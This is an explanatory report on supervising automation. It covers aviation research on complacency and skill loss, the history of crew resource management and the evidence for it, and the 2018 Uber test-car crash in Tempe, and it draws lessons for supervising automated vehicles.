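# Aviation Safety Practices for Supervising Automated Vehicles: Crew Resource Management, Fatigue and Taking Over from Automation

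## Why does supervising automation create problems that manual control does not?

Supervising automation means watching a machine work and stepping in when it fails or reaches its limits. Airline pilots have done a growing share of their work this way since the 1970s. Test drivers in automated cars, owners of cars that steer themselves on motorways and staff who help robotaxis from a control room now do it too. The job is usually easier than manual control, but hours of watching prepare people poorly for the few moments when they have to act. Airlines responded with crew resource management (training in communication, cross-checking and speaking up), limits on fatigue and practice in taking over. Research on attention and skill, much of it done in cockpits and control rooms before 1995, explains why these measures were needed.

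### How pilots became monitors

By 1980 an airliner could have an autopilot that held its height and heading, autothrottles that set engine power, and an inertial navigation system that followed a route the crew had entered before departure. Wiener and Curry (1980), in the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, wrote that cheap microprocessors, the accident record and the price of fuel were driving the trend toward automation. Investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to "human error". Jet fuel rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and a 3% saving in fuel could have raised profits at one large US carrier by 23%.

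Some of the new equipment worked very well. In 1974, Congress mandated ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. Crashes into terrain then fell sharply in the United States and worldwide, but pilots complained about false alarms. The number of warnings of all kinds was also growing, from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747.

The next generation, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 of the early 1980s, went further, with flight-management computers at the centre of the cockpit. The trade publication FlightGlobal later quoted NASA researchers on an "inadvertent change in the role of the pilot", who had become more of a monitor and less of a commander. The change does seem inadvertent, since engineers had designed the equipment and left the pilot with the remaining tasks.

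An accident had already shown how that job could go wrong. On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and worked on the light, but had trouble putting the bulb back. According to Wiener and Curry, nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was sinking in a slow spiral. The instruments showed the descent, an altitude chime sounded, and a radar controller who saw the aircraft losing height made an ambiguous inquiry. The crew still had not noticed the descent when they flew into the Everglades.

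### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation. It is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them from the system.

Designers' errors are another source of trouble. Wiener and Curry described the case of a Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, that took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. The device senses when an engine loses power and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A broken hydraulic hose triggered it on a healthy engine, the crew shut down the other one, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific.

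Designers leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the operator in doing them. In practice, the operator must monitor the automation and, when it is not working, take over or call someone who can.

An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, which fades without use. Timing and the sense of how far to move a control suffer most. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like the novice. Worse, that operator will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier.

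Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall knowledge more quickly when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

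The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must act at once on an automated plant lacks this understanding and has to make decisions with very little information. The automation hands over control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

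Monitoring is contradictory because the operator must check a system that the company installed to do the job better than the operator. The computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Autopilots often did not, and Wiener and Curry cite a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

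Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training because the daily work provides no practice.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and ran no experiment. In 1980, the evidence that automation eroded airline pilots' skills came mostly from trainers. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited skill loss, but they did have a letter from a flight training manager. The manager had found that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to the older 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their en-route training time. Many pilots had also begun switching off the autopilot on their own initiative to maintain their manual flying skills.

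### Complacency, vigilance and being out of the loop

Researchers have since separated several problems that Bainbridge's argument combines. One is automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has worked reliably so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. In some conditions the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. In others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant conditions were substantially worse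 at detecting the routine's failures than people in the alternating conditions.

When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automated routine was. At least in this experiment, then, complacency had less to do with laziness than with how busy people divide their attention. They shifted it away from the system that never seemed to change. Some of the automation in the constant condition was consistently poor, which suggests that people can become complacent about an unvarying system even when it doesn't work very well.

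Vigilance decline means that people watching for rare signals get worse at detecting them over time, even when they have no other task. The standard evidence comes from Norman Mackworth's research, published in 1950, in which people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Bainbridge concluded, based on such studies, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Vigilance decline is a form of task-related fatigue, which comes from the work itself and can affect someone who has slept well.

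The half-hour figure is a rule of thumb based on detecting simple signals. Wiener and Curry pointed out that real monitoring takes more thought than spotting a light. For example, a pilot 100 miles from the destination at 200 miles an hour, burning 100 gallons an hour with 40 gallons left, has to work out that the aircraft needs 50 gallons to get there. In 1980 they left open whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse with time on watch.

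Supervisors are out of the loop when they no longer follow the situation closely enough to act on it at once. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found no consensus among researchers on what the term means, and proposed their own definition in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports a classic experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that encodes specialist advice, which was then made to fail. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around them and what would happen next, took longer to decide what to do. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced the loss of awareness, which was most likely caused by the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving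 it.

That last point matters for design because a driver can have both eyes on the road and still not have caught up with what is happening. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, a review covering road, air, sea and rail, add that people must recover their awareness before they can intervene effectively, and that there may not be time to do so.

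### How a backup becomes the main check

On 31 August 1988 Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727 with 108 people aboard, tried to take off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted. These panels extend from the wings to provide enough lift at low speed. The aircraft rolled violently and struck the ground about 22 seconds after lifting off. Fourteen people died. The account below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Boeing 727-232, N473DA, Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, Texas* (1989).

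The first officer would normally have set the flaps soon after leaving the ramp, but at that moment ramp control told the crew to give way to another aircraft. A checklist and a long conversation with a flight attendant followed. The crew had shut down one engine to save fuel while they waited, and had put off part of the checklist until the restart. When the tower moved them to the front of the queue, they rushed through the remaining items. The second officer called "Flaps", and in less than a second the first officer gave the normal answer, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." He should have been reading it off two gauges and a lamp, but the Board concluded that he answered without looking at them.

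The mistake should have set off a warning horn, which sounds when a pilot advances the throttle for take-off with the flaps retracted, but the horn stayed silent. Three weeks earlier, an inspection had found it "weak and intermittent", and mechanics had replaced it. The real fault may well have been elsewhere in the circuit, and investigators found contamination inside the switch that arms the system. During the take-off run, the second officer saw that a green light, which comes on only when the flaps are extended, had not come on. He did not mention it because the flight did not require the system that the light belonged to.

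The NTSB report includes testimony from a professor of management sciences, who counted six lines of defence against a human error:

1. the crew's own vigilance and procedures
2. a second crew member who notices
3. instruments and displays
4. warning devices
5. people outside the crew, such as controllers
6. machines that correct the error themselves

On flight 1141, the first three checks had failed before the crew advanced the throttles. The captain was busy steering onto the runway, the second officer was hurrying through his checklist, and nobody had read the gauges. That left the warning horn, meant as a backup, as the main check, and it did not work.

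A crew's checks can weaken even if the crew never relied on the warning horn. The flaps are nearly always at 15 and the light is nearly always green, so the spoken answer becomes a habit, and the checks that come before the alarm become less careful without anyone deciding to drop them. In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked when operators come to use warnings as primary devices, and whether that is sound. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm itself has failed, and at Dallas nobody noticed.

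### Who supervises automated vehicles

Automated road vehicles are raising the same questions again. *Lessons Lost*, from the US research organisation MITRE, warns that aviation research done between 1970 and 2000 has been forgotten as the engineers who knew it retire. Who needs those lessons depends on how the vehicle and the human divide the work. The usual scale for describing this division has six levels and comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

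At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake momentarily in an emergency. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 (partial automation) it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Level 3 (conditional automation) is the first level at which the driver may stop watching the road. The car drives itself within set conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car (high automation) also drives itself only within set conditions, but it reaches a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 car would need no human help anywhere a person could drive.

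| Supervisor | Automation | What the person must do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a partly automated car | Level 2 | Watch the road and correct the car | At once, possibly with no warning |
| Owner of a conditionally automated car | Level 3 | Stay awake and available, and take over on request | Within the time budget, often about ten seconds |
| Safety driver | Usually a Level 4 system under test | Watch the road and the system, and take over before an error becomes a crash | At once, possibly with no warning |
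| Remote assistant | Level 4 | Advise the vehicle or authorise a manoeuvre, without steering or braking | Usually seconds to minutes, while the vehicle waits |
| Remote driver | Varies | Steer, brake or accelerate from a distance | Continuously, with the delay of the data link added |

The automation levels describe what the system is meant to do, which can be misleading about the person's job. A safety driver supervises a vehicle that should need no one once it is finished. During testing, the vehicle may fail without detecting the failure, so the safety driver has the same monitoring task as a Level 2 owner, for a whole shift. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres every second, and Level 2 driving relies on the human to respond even to failures that develop within a few seconds. For such failures, Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response and, where none is possible and the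 consequences of failure are unacceptable, not building the process at all.

At Level 3, the driver receives a takeover request and has a limited time to respond. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it begins to stop by itself. That is ample time to grasp the steering wheel, but it may not be enough to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing after half an hour of watching a film.

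Bainbridge preferred to let the machine shut itself down wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Level 4 comes closest to this remedy, since a robotaxi can often stop itself, while an aircraft in flight cannot. The remote assistant therefore tends to have more time than anyone in a driving seat, but starts with less knowledge of the situation, because the request may concern a street the assistant has not been watching and can see only through the vehicle's cameras. A remote driver has to understand the scene from the same limited view and also use that view to control the vehicle.

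## What is crew resource management, and has it been shown to prevent accidents?

Crew resource management (CRM) teaches a crew to use all the people, information and equipment available to it. US airlines adopted it in the 1980s, after crashes in which the crew had the information they needed but did not act on it. Trainees like the courses, and many studies find that the training changes their behavior, at least for a while. Nobody has shown convincingly that CRM prevents airline accidents, which may be too rare for anyone ever to show it.

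### United Airlines flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a heavy thump. A corroded part had failed, letting the right main gear fall freely. The fall broke a switch, so the cockpit lights no longer confirmed that the gear was down. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed both main legs locked. The manual then allowed the captain to land at his discretion. He chose to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew went over the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

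The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for about an hour. It stayed in the air for an hour and two minutes. The engines failed one after another from 18:06, and the aircraft crashed at about 18:15 in a wooded suburb six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

The first officer had asked about fuel several times, and about 15 minutes before the crash the flight engineer told the captain that they had "about three on the fuel", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said "Okay" and began explaining what to do if the gear collapsed on touchdown. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport, but it flew away and was more than three times as far out when the first engine failed. The first officer said they were losing an engine, and the captain asked why.

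The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or not got their concern across. Nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. The Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to have airlines teach captains the merits of "participative management" and teach the rest of the cockpit crew to be assertive.

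Rank and experience may have made it harder to object. The captain had 27,638 flying hours, the first officer 5,209 and the flight engineer 3,895. The FAA's later account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, suggests that this gap made the other two more likely to rely on the captain's decisions and less likely to question them openly.

### From "charm school" to threat and error management

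In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines on its research into the causes of accidents. The researchers traced the human errors behind most crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. They called their proposed remedy cockpit resource management, and many airlines left planning to develop courses. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) divides the training that followed into five generations.

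United Airlines began the first comprehensive US programme in 1981, with help from consultants who trained corporate managers. The programme borrowed heavily from the Managerial Grid, a seminar method in which participants diagnose their own management style. Courses of this period tried to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew members more assertive, but gave little guidance on what pilots should do in the cockpit. Many used games unrelated to flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", in which pilots ranked the supplies they would need to survive. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

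By the time NASA held a second workshop in 1986, newer courses treated the crew as a team, and the name was changing from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management. Delta's programme, which was typical, taught briefing, stress management, situational awareness and ways to break a chain of errors before it ended in catastrophe. Pilots liked the newer courses better, though they still complained of "psycho-babble" and particularly disliked the word "synergy".

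CRM training spread in the early 1990s to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and several airlines added modules on cockpit automation. Helmreich and colleagues thought this expansion filled a real need but may have diluted the original aim of reducing error. In 1990 the FAA created a voluntary scheme that let airlines design their own training. Airlines that joined had to give every flight crew CRM training and practice in full simulated flights, and to build CRM into technical training. Some airlines also added CRM behaviours to their checklists.

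Helmreich's own group proposed the fifth generation of CRM, so their account of it is not neutral. They argued that pilots had learned to work together without learning why it mattered. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better." Their version assumes that people will always make errors, and gives the crew three chances to deal with each one.

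In their example, a pilot enters a wrong waypoint (a point on the route) into the flight computer, which then steers the aircraft toward a mountain. Briefing carefully and checking the entry as the pilot makes it should avoid the error. If the wrong waypoint is still entered, a cross-check before the crew activates it should trap the error. If the aircraft has already turned, a pilot who is monitoring its position can notice the error and limit its consequences.

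An airline that wants to learn from errors also has to stop punishing people who admit them, though it does not have to tolerate deliberate violations. American Airlines set up a confidential reporting programme with its pilots' union and the FAA, and received nearly 6,000 reports in two years.

Since the early 2000s, courses have centred on threat and error management, which Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, list as a sixth generation of CRM. A threat is something outside the crew's actions that makes an error more likely or more dangerous, such as bad weather or a faulty system. Crews learn to anticipate threats and catch their own mistakes. On flight 173, the broken gear indication was a threat that helped cause the crew's error of losing track of the fuel. Critics object that the model assumes crews can identify most threats beforehand, which is not always true.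 Pollitt and colleagues also doubt that the generations were ever distinct, and describe a slow, piecemeal evolution.

### How the parts work in a cockpit

An exchange on flight 173 shows what the practices are for. At 17:50, with a little under 5,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain asked the flight engineer to work out the landing weight for "about another fifteen minutes". The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The captain confirmed and told the engineer to allow for three or four thousand pounds of fuel. The engineer replied that this was not enough and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". He then filled in the card using 3,000 pounds. Soon afterwards, the captain had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

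The captain's figure was impossible, because fifteen minutes of circling would burn 3,300 pounds of fuel and leave less than 2,000. All three men had the numbers to work this out.

A **briefing** sets out the plan and each person's job before the work begins. Here the captain might have told the first officer to fly, handled the landing gear problem himself and asked the engineer to monitor the fuel. He might also have set a time to leave the holding pattern, whether or not the cabin was ready. The NTSB thought crews should routinely set such a deadline. The captain had not given the flight attendants a deadline, because he assumed 10 or 15 minutes would be enough.

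In **challenge and response**, one person calls out an item and another checks it and answers. Pilots know it best from checklists, though the Dallas crew answered "green light" out of habit, without looking. The crew of Flight 173 could have used it to monitor their fuel. Every five minutes, the engineer would call out how many minutes of fuel remained, and the captain would have to answer with a decision to stay in the air or land.

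**Graded assertiveness** gives a junior crew member a way to become more direct by steps. Airlines teach different versions, but they run roughly as follows:

1. ask a question or point out a fact
2. say that you are concerned, and why
3. propose a specific action
4. give an unmistakable warning and, if the other pilot still does not respond, take over

The question "Fifteen minutes?" is an example of the first step, and the engineer's warning was roughly an example of the second. Neither man then said that they should turn toward the airport now. The first officer said they should get the aircraft on the ground only after an engine had stopped. Current UK CAA guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, addresses this hesitation by having airlines teach the pilot monitoring when to intervene and how to do it in time.

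In a **read-back**, the listener repeats a message so that the speaker can correct it. The first officer read headings back to the Portland controllers throughout. He also repeated the fuel figure, "Five", when the captain gave it to him. A read-back catches a misheard number, but here everyone had heard the number correctly and nobody had converted it into minutes.

Crews practise all this in **full simulated flights**, which airlines call line-oriented flight training. A complete crew flies a realistic trip in a simulator, with the usual radio calls and paperwork, and a problem develops. The instructor lets them deal with it and discusses it with them afterwards. An engineer who has learned in a classroom why he should speak up can then practise doing it while the captain is talking to someone else.

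### What the training changes

Researchers usually evaluate CRM training at Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards and whether the organisation became safer or more productive. There is plenty of evidence on the first level and less on each one after it.

People like crew resource management (CRM) training. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found an average rating of 4 out of 5. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of hospital teams and found an average of 4.25. The largest sample is the 51,570 survey responses from US Navy aviators examined in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor,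 Jones and colleagues, 2012). About 83% agreed that their unit's CRM programme was improving performance and safety. But about 85% of answers across the whole survey were equally favourable, so the 83% may partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

The results for learning and behaviour are also encouraging, though less consistent. The 2008 analysis found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. In hospitals, O'Dea and colleagues found large effects on knowledge (1.05) and behaviour (1.25) but only a small one on attitudes (0.22). These figures give the difference training made in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 would put the average trained person ahead of nearly 90% of untrained people.

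If CRM changed people's behaviour by changing their attitudes, it would be odd for attitudes to shift so little while behaviour changed so much. Practice may change behaviour more than persuasion does. Raters in a simulator may also reward the behaviours that the course has just taught.

Salas, Wilson and colleagues were more cautious in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), which covered 28 published evaluations in aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. They found mixed results for learning and behaviour, both within and between industries. The difference is probably partly due to method, because a pooled analysis can use only studies that report enough data to calculate an effect, and O'Connor and colleagues complained in 2008 that too few did.

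The evidence for CRM looks weaker under stricter standards. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. Only six evaluations compared trained people with untrained ones or with themselves before the course, reported basic statistics and analysed their questionnaires properly. Two of the six found a benefit, one had mixed results and three found no effect. All six measured the effects right after the training.

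One of the two positive results came from a simulator study of nuclear operators. The trained group was also more experienced, and the people who scored the teams had designed and taught the course. Six evaluations are too few to show that CRM fails in these industries, but its reputation there has little support from sound tests.

Havinga and colleagues also found no agreement on how CRM is supposed to work. Of the 42 publications they examined on this question, 24% linked CRM to following procedures more closely, 21% described it as something other than procedures and the rest did not specify. An evaluation that finds an effect from one CRM course is therefore weak evidence that a different CRM course would have the same effect.

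More recent evaluations come mostly from hospitals. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students*, a 2026 review, includes a controlled study by Chan and colleagues on severe bleeding after childbirth. Both groups had lessons on the condition, and one also had CRM-based simulator training. The group with simulator training scored higher on teamwork overall, including communication and situational awareness, but no better on decision-making.

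*Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture* (2025) covers a decade of training in one hospital department. It reports better attitudes and behaviour but leaves the effect on patients for later studies to examine. In 2026, Pollitt and colleagues noted that earlier calls for more rigorous evaluation in airlines seemed to have led to few new studies.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

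Helmreich and colleagues argued that comparing accident rates with and without CRM will never support a strong conclusion about whether it prevents accidents, because airline accidents are too rare and CRM programmes too varied.

Accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from one airline's record whether CRM prevents them. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights. It can expect five accidents in ten years, or two or three if CRM halves the risk. But even if its risk had not changed, it would have two or fewer by chance in about one decade out of eight. Combining many airlines would give more accidents to count, but it would mix good CRM courses with poor ones. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control have changed over the same decades, and any of these changes could account for an improvement.

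Military flying has more accidents, so an effect should be easier to detect there. In the Navy study, O'Connor and colleagues looked at 238 serious mishaps involving fighters, other tactical jets and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. Each had killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or caused more than a million dollars of damage. The researchers used 10,000 simulated runs to calculate how much the yearly numbers would vary by chance if the underlying rate stayed the same, and the real numbers varied no more than that. Neither the overall rate nor the rate of mishaps involving a CRM failure changed significantly.

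This is weaker evidence against CRM than it looks. All eleven years came after the Navy introduced the training in the late 1980s, so the steady rate doesn't show what would have happened without it. There was also no untrained group for comparison, because every naval aviator has to take CRM. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed how crews trained, and new aircraft came into service, both of which could have affected the rate.

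Investigators found a CRM failure in 69% of the mishaps, compared with 56% in an earlier Navy study covering 1990 to 1996. The share can rise when other causes become less common or when investigators get better at looking for poor teamwork, so the increase does not mean the training made crews worse.

Earlier Navy research was contradictory. A 1991 study reported fewer mishaps from aircrew error after CRM training, but a 1999 study found no effect. According to O'Connor and colleagues, a review of 27 studies of military CRM concluded that the training improved mishap rates, while reviews across several industries found too little evidence to decide.

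In other industries, it is also hard to tell whether CRM caused improvements in safety. A shipping company described by Havinga and colleagues improved greatly on several safety measures between 1992, when it began CRM, and 1996. But it also introduced three other safety programmes in those years, and accidents were falling across the industry. *The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training* (2025) cites an intensive-care study in which complications and deaths fell after staff received CRM training and new safety checklists. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the checklists.

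Near-miss reports are more numerous than accidents, but crews file them voluntarily, so nobody knows how many events go unreported. A good reporting programme can also make an airline look more dangerous by increasing the number of reports. Simulator checks can mislead because a crew may cooperate well in front of an examiner but not on normal flights.

Helmreich and colleagues therefore preferred line audits, in which observers watch ordinary flights and the crew's jobs are not at stake. They reported that audits showed the desired changes in behaviour where airlines combined CRM with full simulated flights and repeated the training. This is probably the most relevant evidence for airlines, although crews still know they are being observed.

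### Where the training does not take hold

The same researchers surveyed pilots several years after their first CRM course and found that they accepted its basic ideas less than before, even with refresher training. The researchers could only guess at the reasons. Management may not have supported CRM, and the senior pilots who check other crews may not have reinforced it. Courses broad enough for every employee may also have become too vague to change behaviour.

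Enthusiasm for crew resource management training held up better in the Navy. Fighter and other tactical jet crews, who had been the least convinced in the early 2000s, became more positive after the Navy adapted the training to their work.

A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM from the start, and chief pilots knew who they were. Remedial training did not help much, even though CRM was created partly to correct domineering captains.

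Ordinary pilots resisted crew resource management less openly. Most of those surveyed around the world believed they made decisions as well in an emergency as in normal flight. Navy aviators surveyed in 2008 and 2009 believed the same about themselves, although they recognised that stress affected their colleagues.

Courses also had less impact when an airline bought them from elsewhere, even within the United States, than when they were designed around its own operations. Abroad, the problem was often national culture. American courses urged first officers to question their captains, which could seem disrespectful in countries with strong deference to authority. But these countries often valued group goals highly, so their pilots might accept the teamwork more readily than Americans attached to the image of the lone flyer. Some airlines rewrote the material in response, and Malaysia's national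 carrier made culture part of its course.

CRM modules on cockpit computers taught pilots to check and acknowledge every change to the flight computer's programming, and to fly by hand instead of typing in a new route when the workload was high or the airspace crowded. Observers on ordinary flights found that a significant share of pilots did neither, which is the finding that matters most for supervising automation. These pilots worked for airlines that took CRM seriously enough to let researchers into the cockpit, so knowing the advice was evidently not enough to make them follow it.

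### What regulators require now

CRM has been compulsory in US civil aviation since 1998, according to *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (2025). Under the current rule, the FAA's *Crew and dispatcher resource management training* (2024), an airline may not use pilots, flight attendants or dispatchers until they have completed approved initial training. The FAA's active guidance on what to teach is still *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004).

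European regulators have revised their guidance more often. In 2015 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added resilience, the effects of surprise and startle, and provisions for computer-based courses to its CRM training guidance. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2025) extends part of the captain's CRM course to pilots who relieve the captain on long flights. The agency made this change because of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its captain had gone to rest. Under UK CAA guidance, simulator sessions should include automation surprises, some caused by the system and some by the pilots.

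Pollitt and colleagues, who include working captains and CRM trainers, argue that longer lists of topics have not made the training better. Regulators tend to add a subject after an accident and leave airlines to decide what to teach about it. Some airlines do this well, but others reduce CRM to a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides or an online module that each pilot completes alone. These formats are a poor way to teach teamwork, and they leave out the practice that the better evaluations included. Pollitt and colleagues also cite research by Perkins and colleagues in which many first officers still hesitated to speak up when the captain had not made them feel safe doing it.

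## Does crew resource management carry over to automated vehicles?

Crew resource management (CRM) assumes that the person at the controls has a partner who can notice a mistake and say so. In an automated vehicle, that partner could be a second employee in the passenger seat or the driving system itself. CRM can teach two people to divide the work and speak up, but it cannot keep a bored colleague alert. CRM is harder to apply to a machine, and aviation regulators have not accepted automation as a substitute for the second pilot.

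### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system had been driving the car, a Volvo XC90, for 19 minutes on a regular 11-mile test loop. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

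| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, about 350 feet ahead, and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
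| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver steers | Takes the wheel at 39 mph |

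The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path partly from where the object had been, but it discarded that history every time it changed the object's label. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and used motorised dummies for practice. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

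When the system detected an emergency, it waited for a second, without alerting the driver, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. Braking within the cap could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car covered the remaining distance, about 12 feet, in a fifth of a second.

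The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly and that the driver did nothing. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

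With those systems off, the safety driver was the only remaining safeguard. Video service records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The camera shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no interaction then. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react to avoid her.

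### Blaming the driver

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found no sign that she was tired. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and having no measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, contributed by crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Arizona contributed by supervising testing too loosely.

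Uber's test group had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job in addition to his own, though he had no experience managing safety. The cameras in the cars could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, footage checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of the Tempe driver, who had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

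In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors and accidents, calls the verdict on the driver astonishing. He points out that the NTSB accepted that people are very poor at watching reliable automation and that Uber had given her exactly this task. Green thinks the important question is why she felt comfortable looking away. She had completed the same loop 73 times, and he argues that experience had taught her that nothing would happen. He also argues that investigators tend to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent this one, and one of its engineers had raised concerns a few days earlier.

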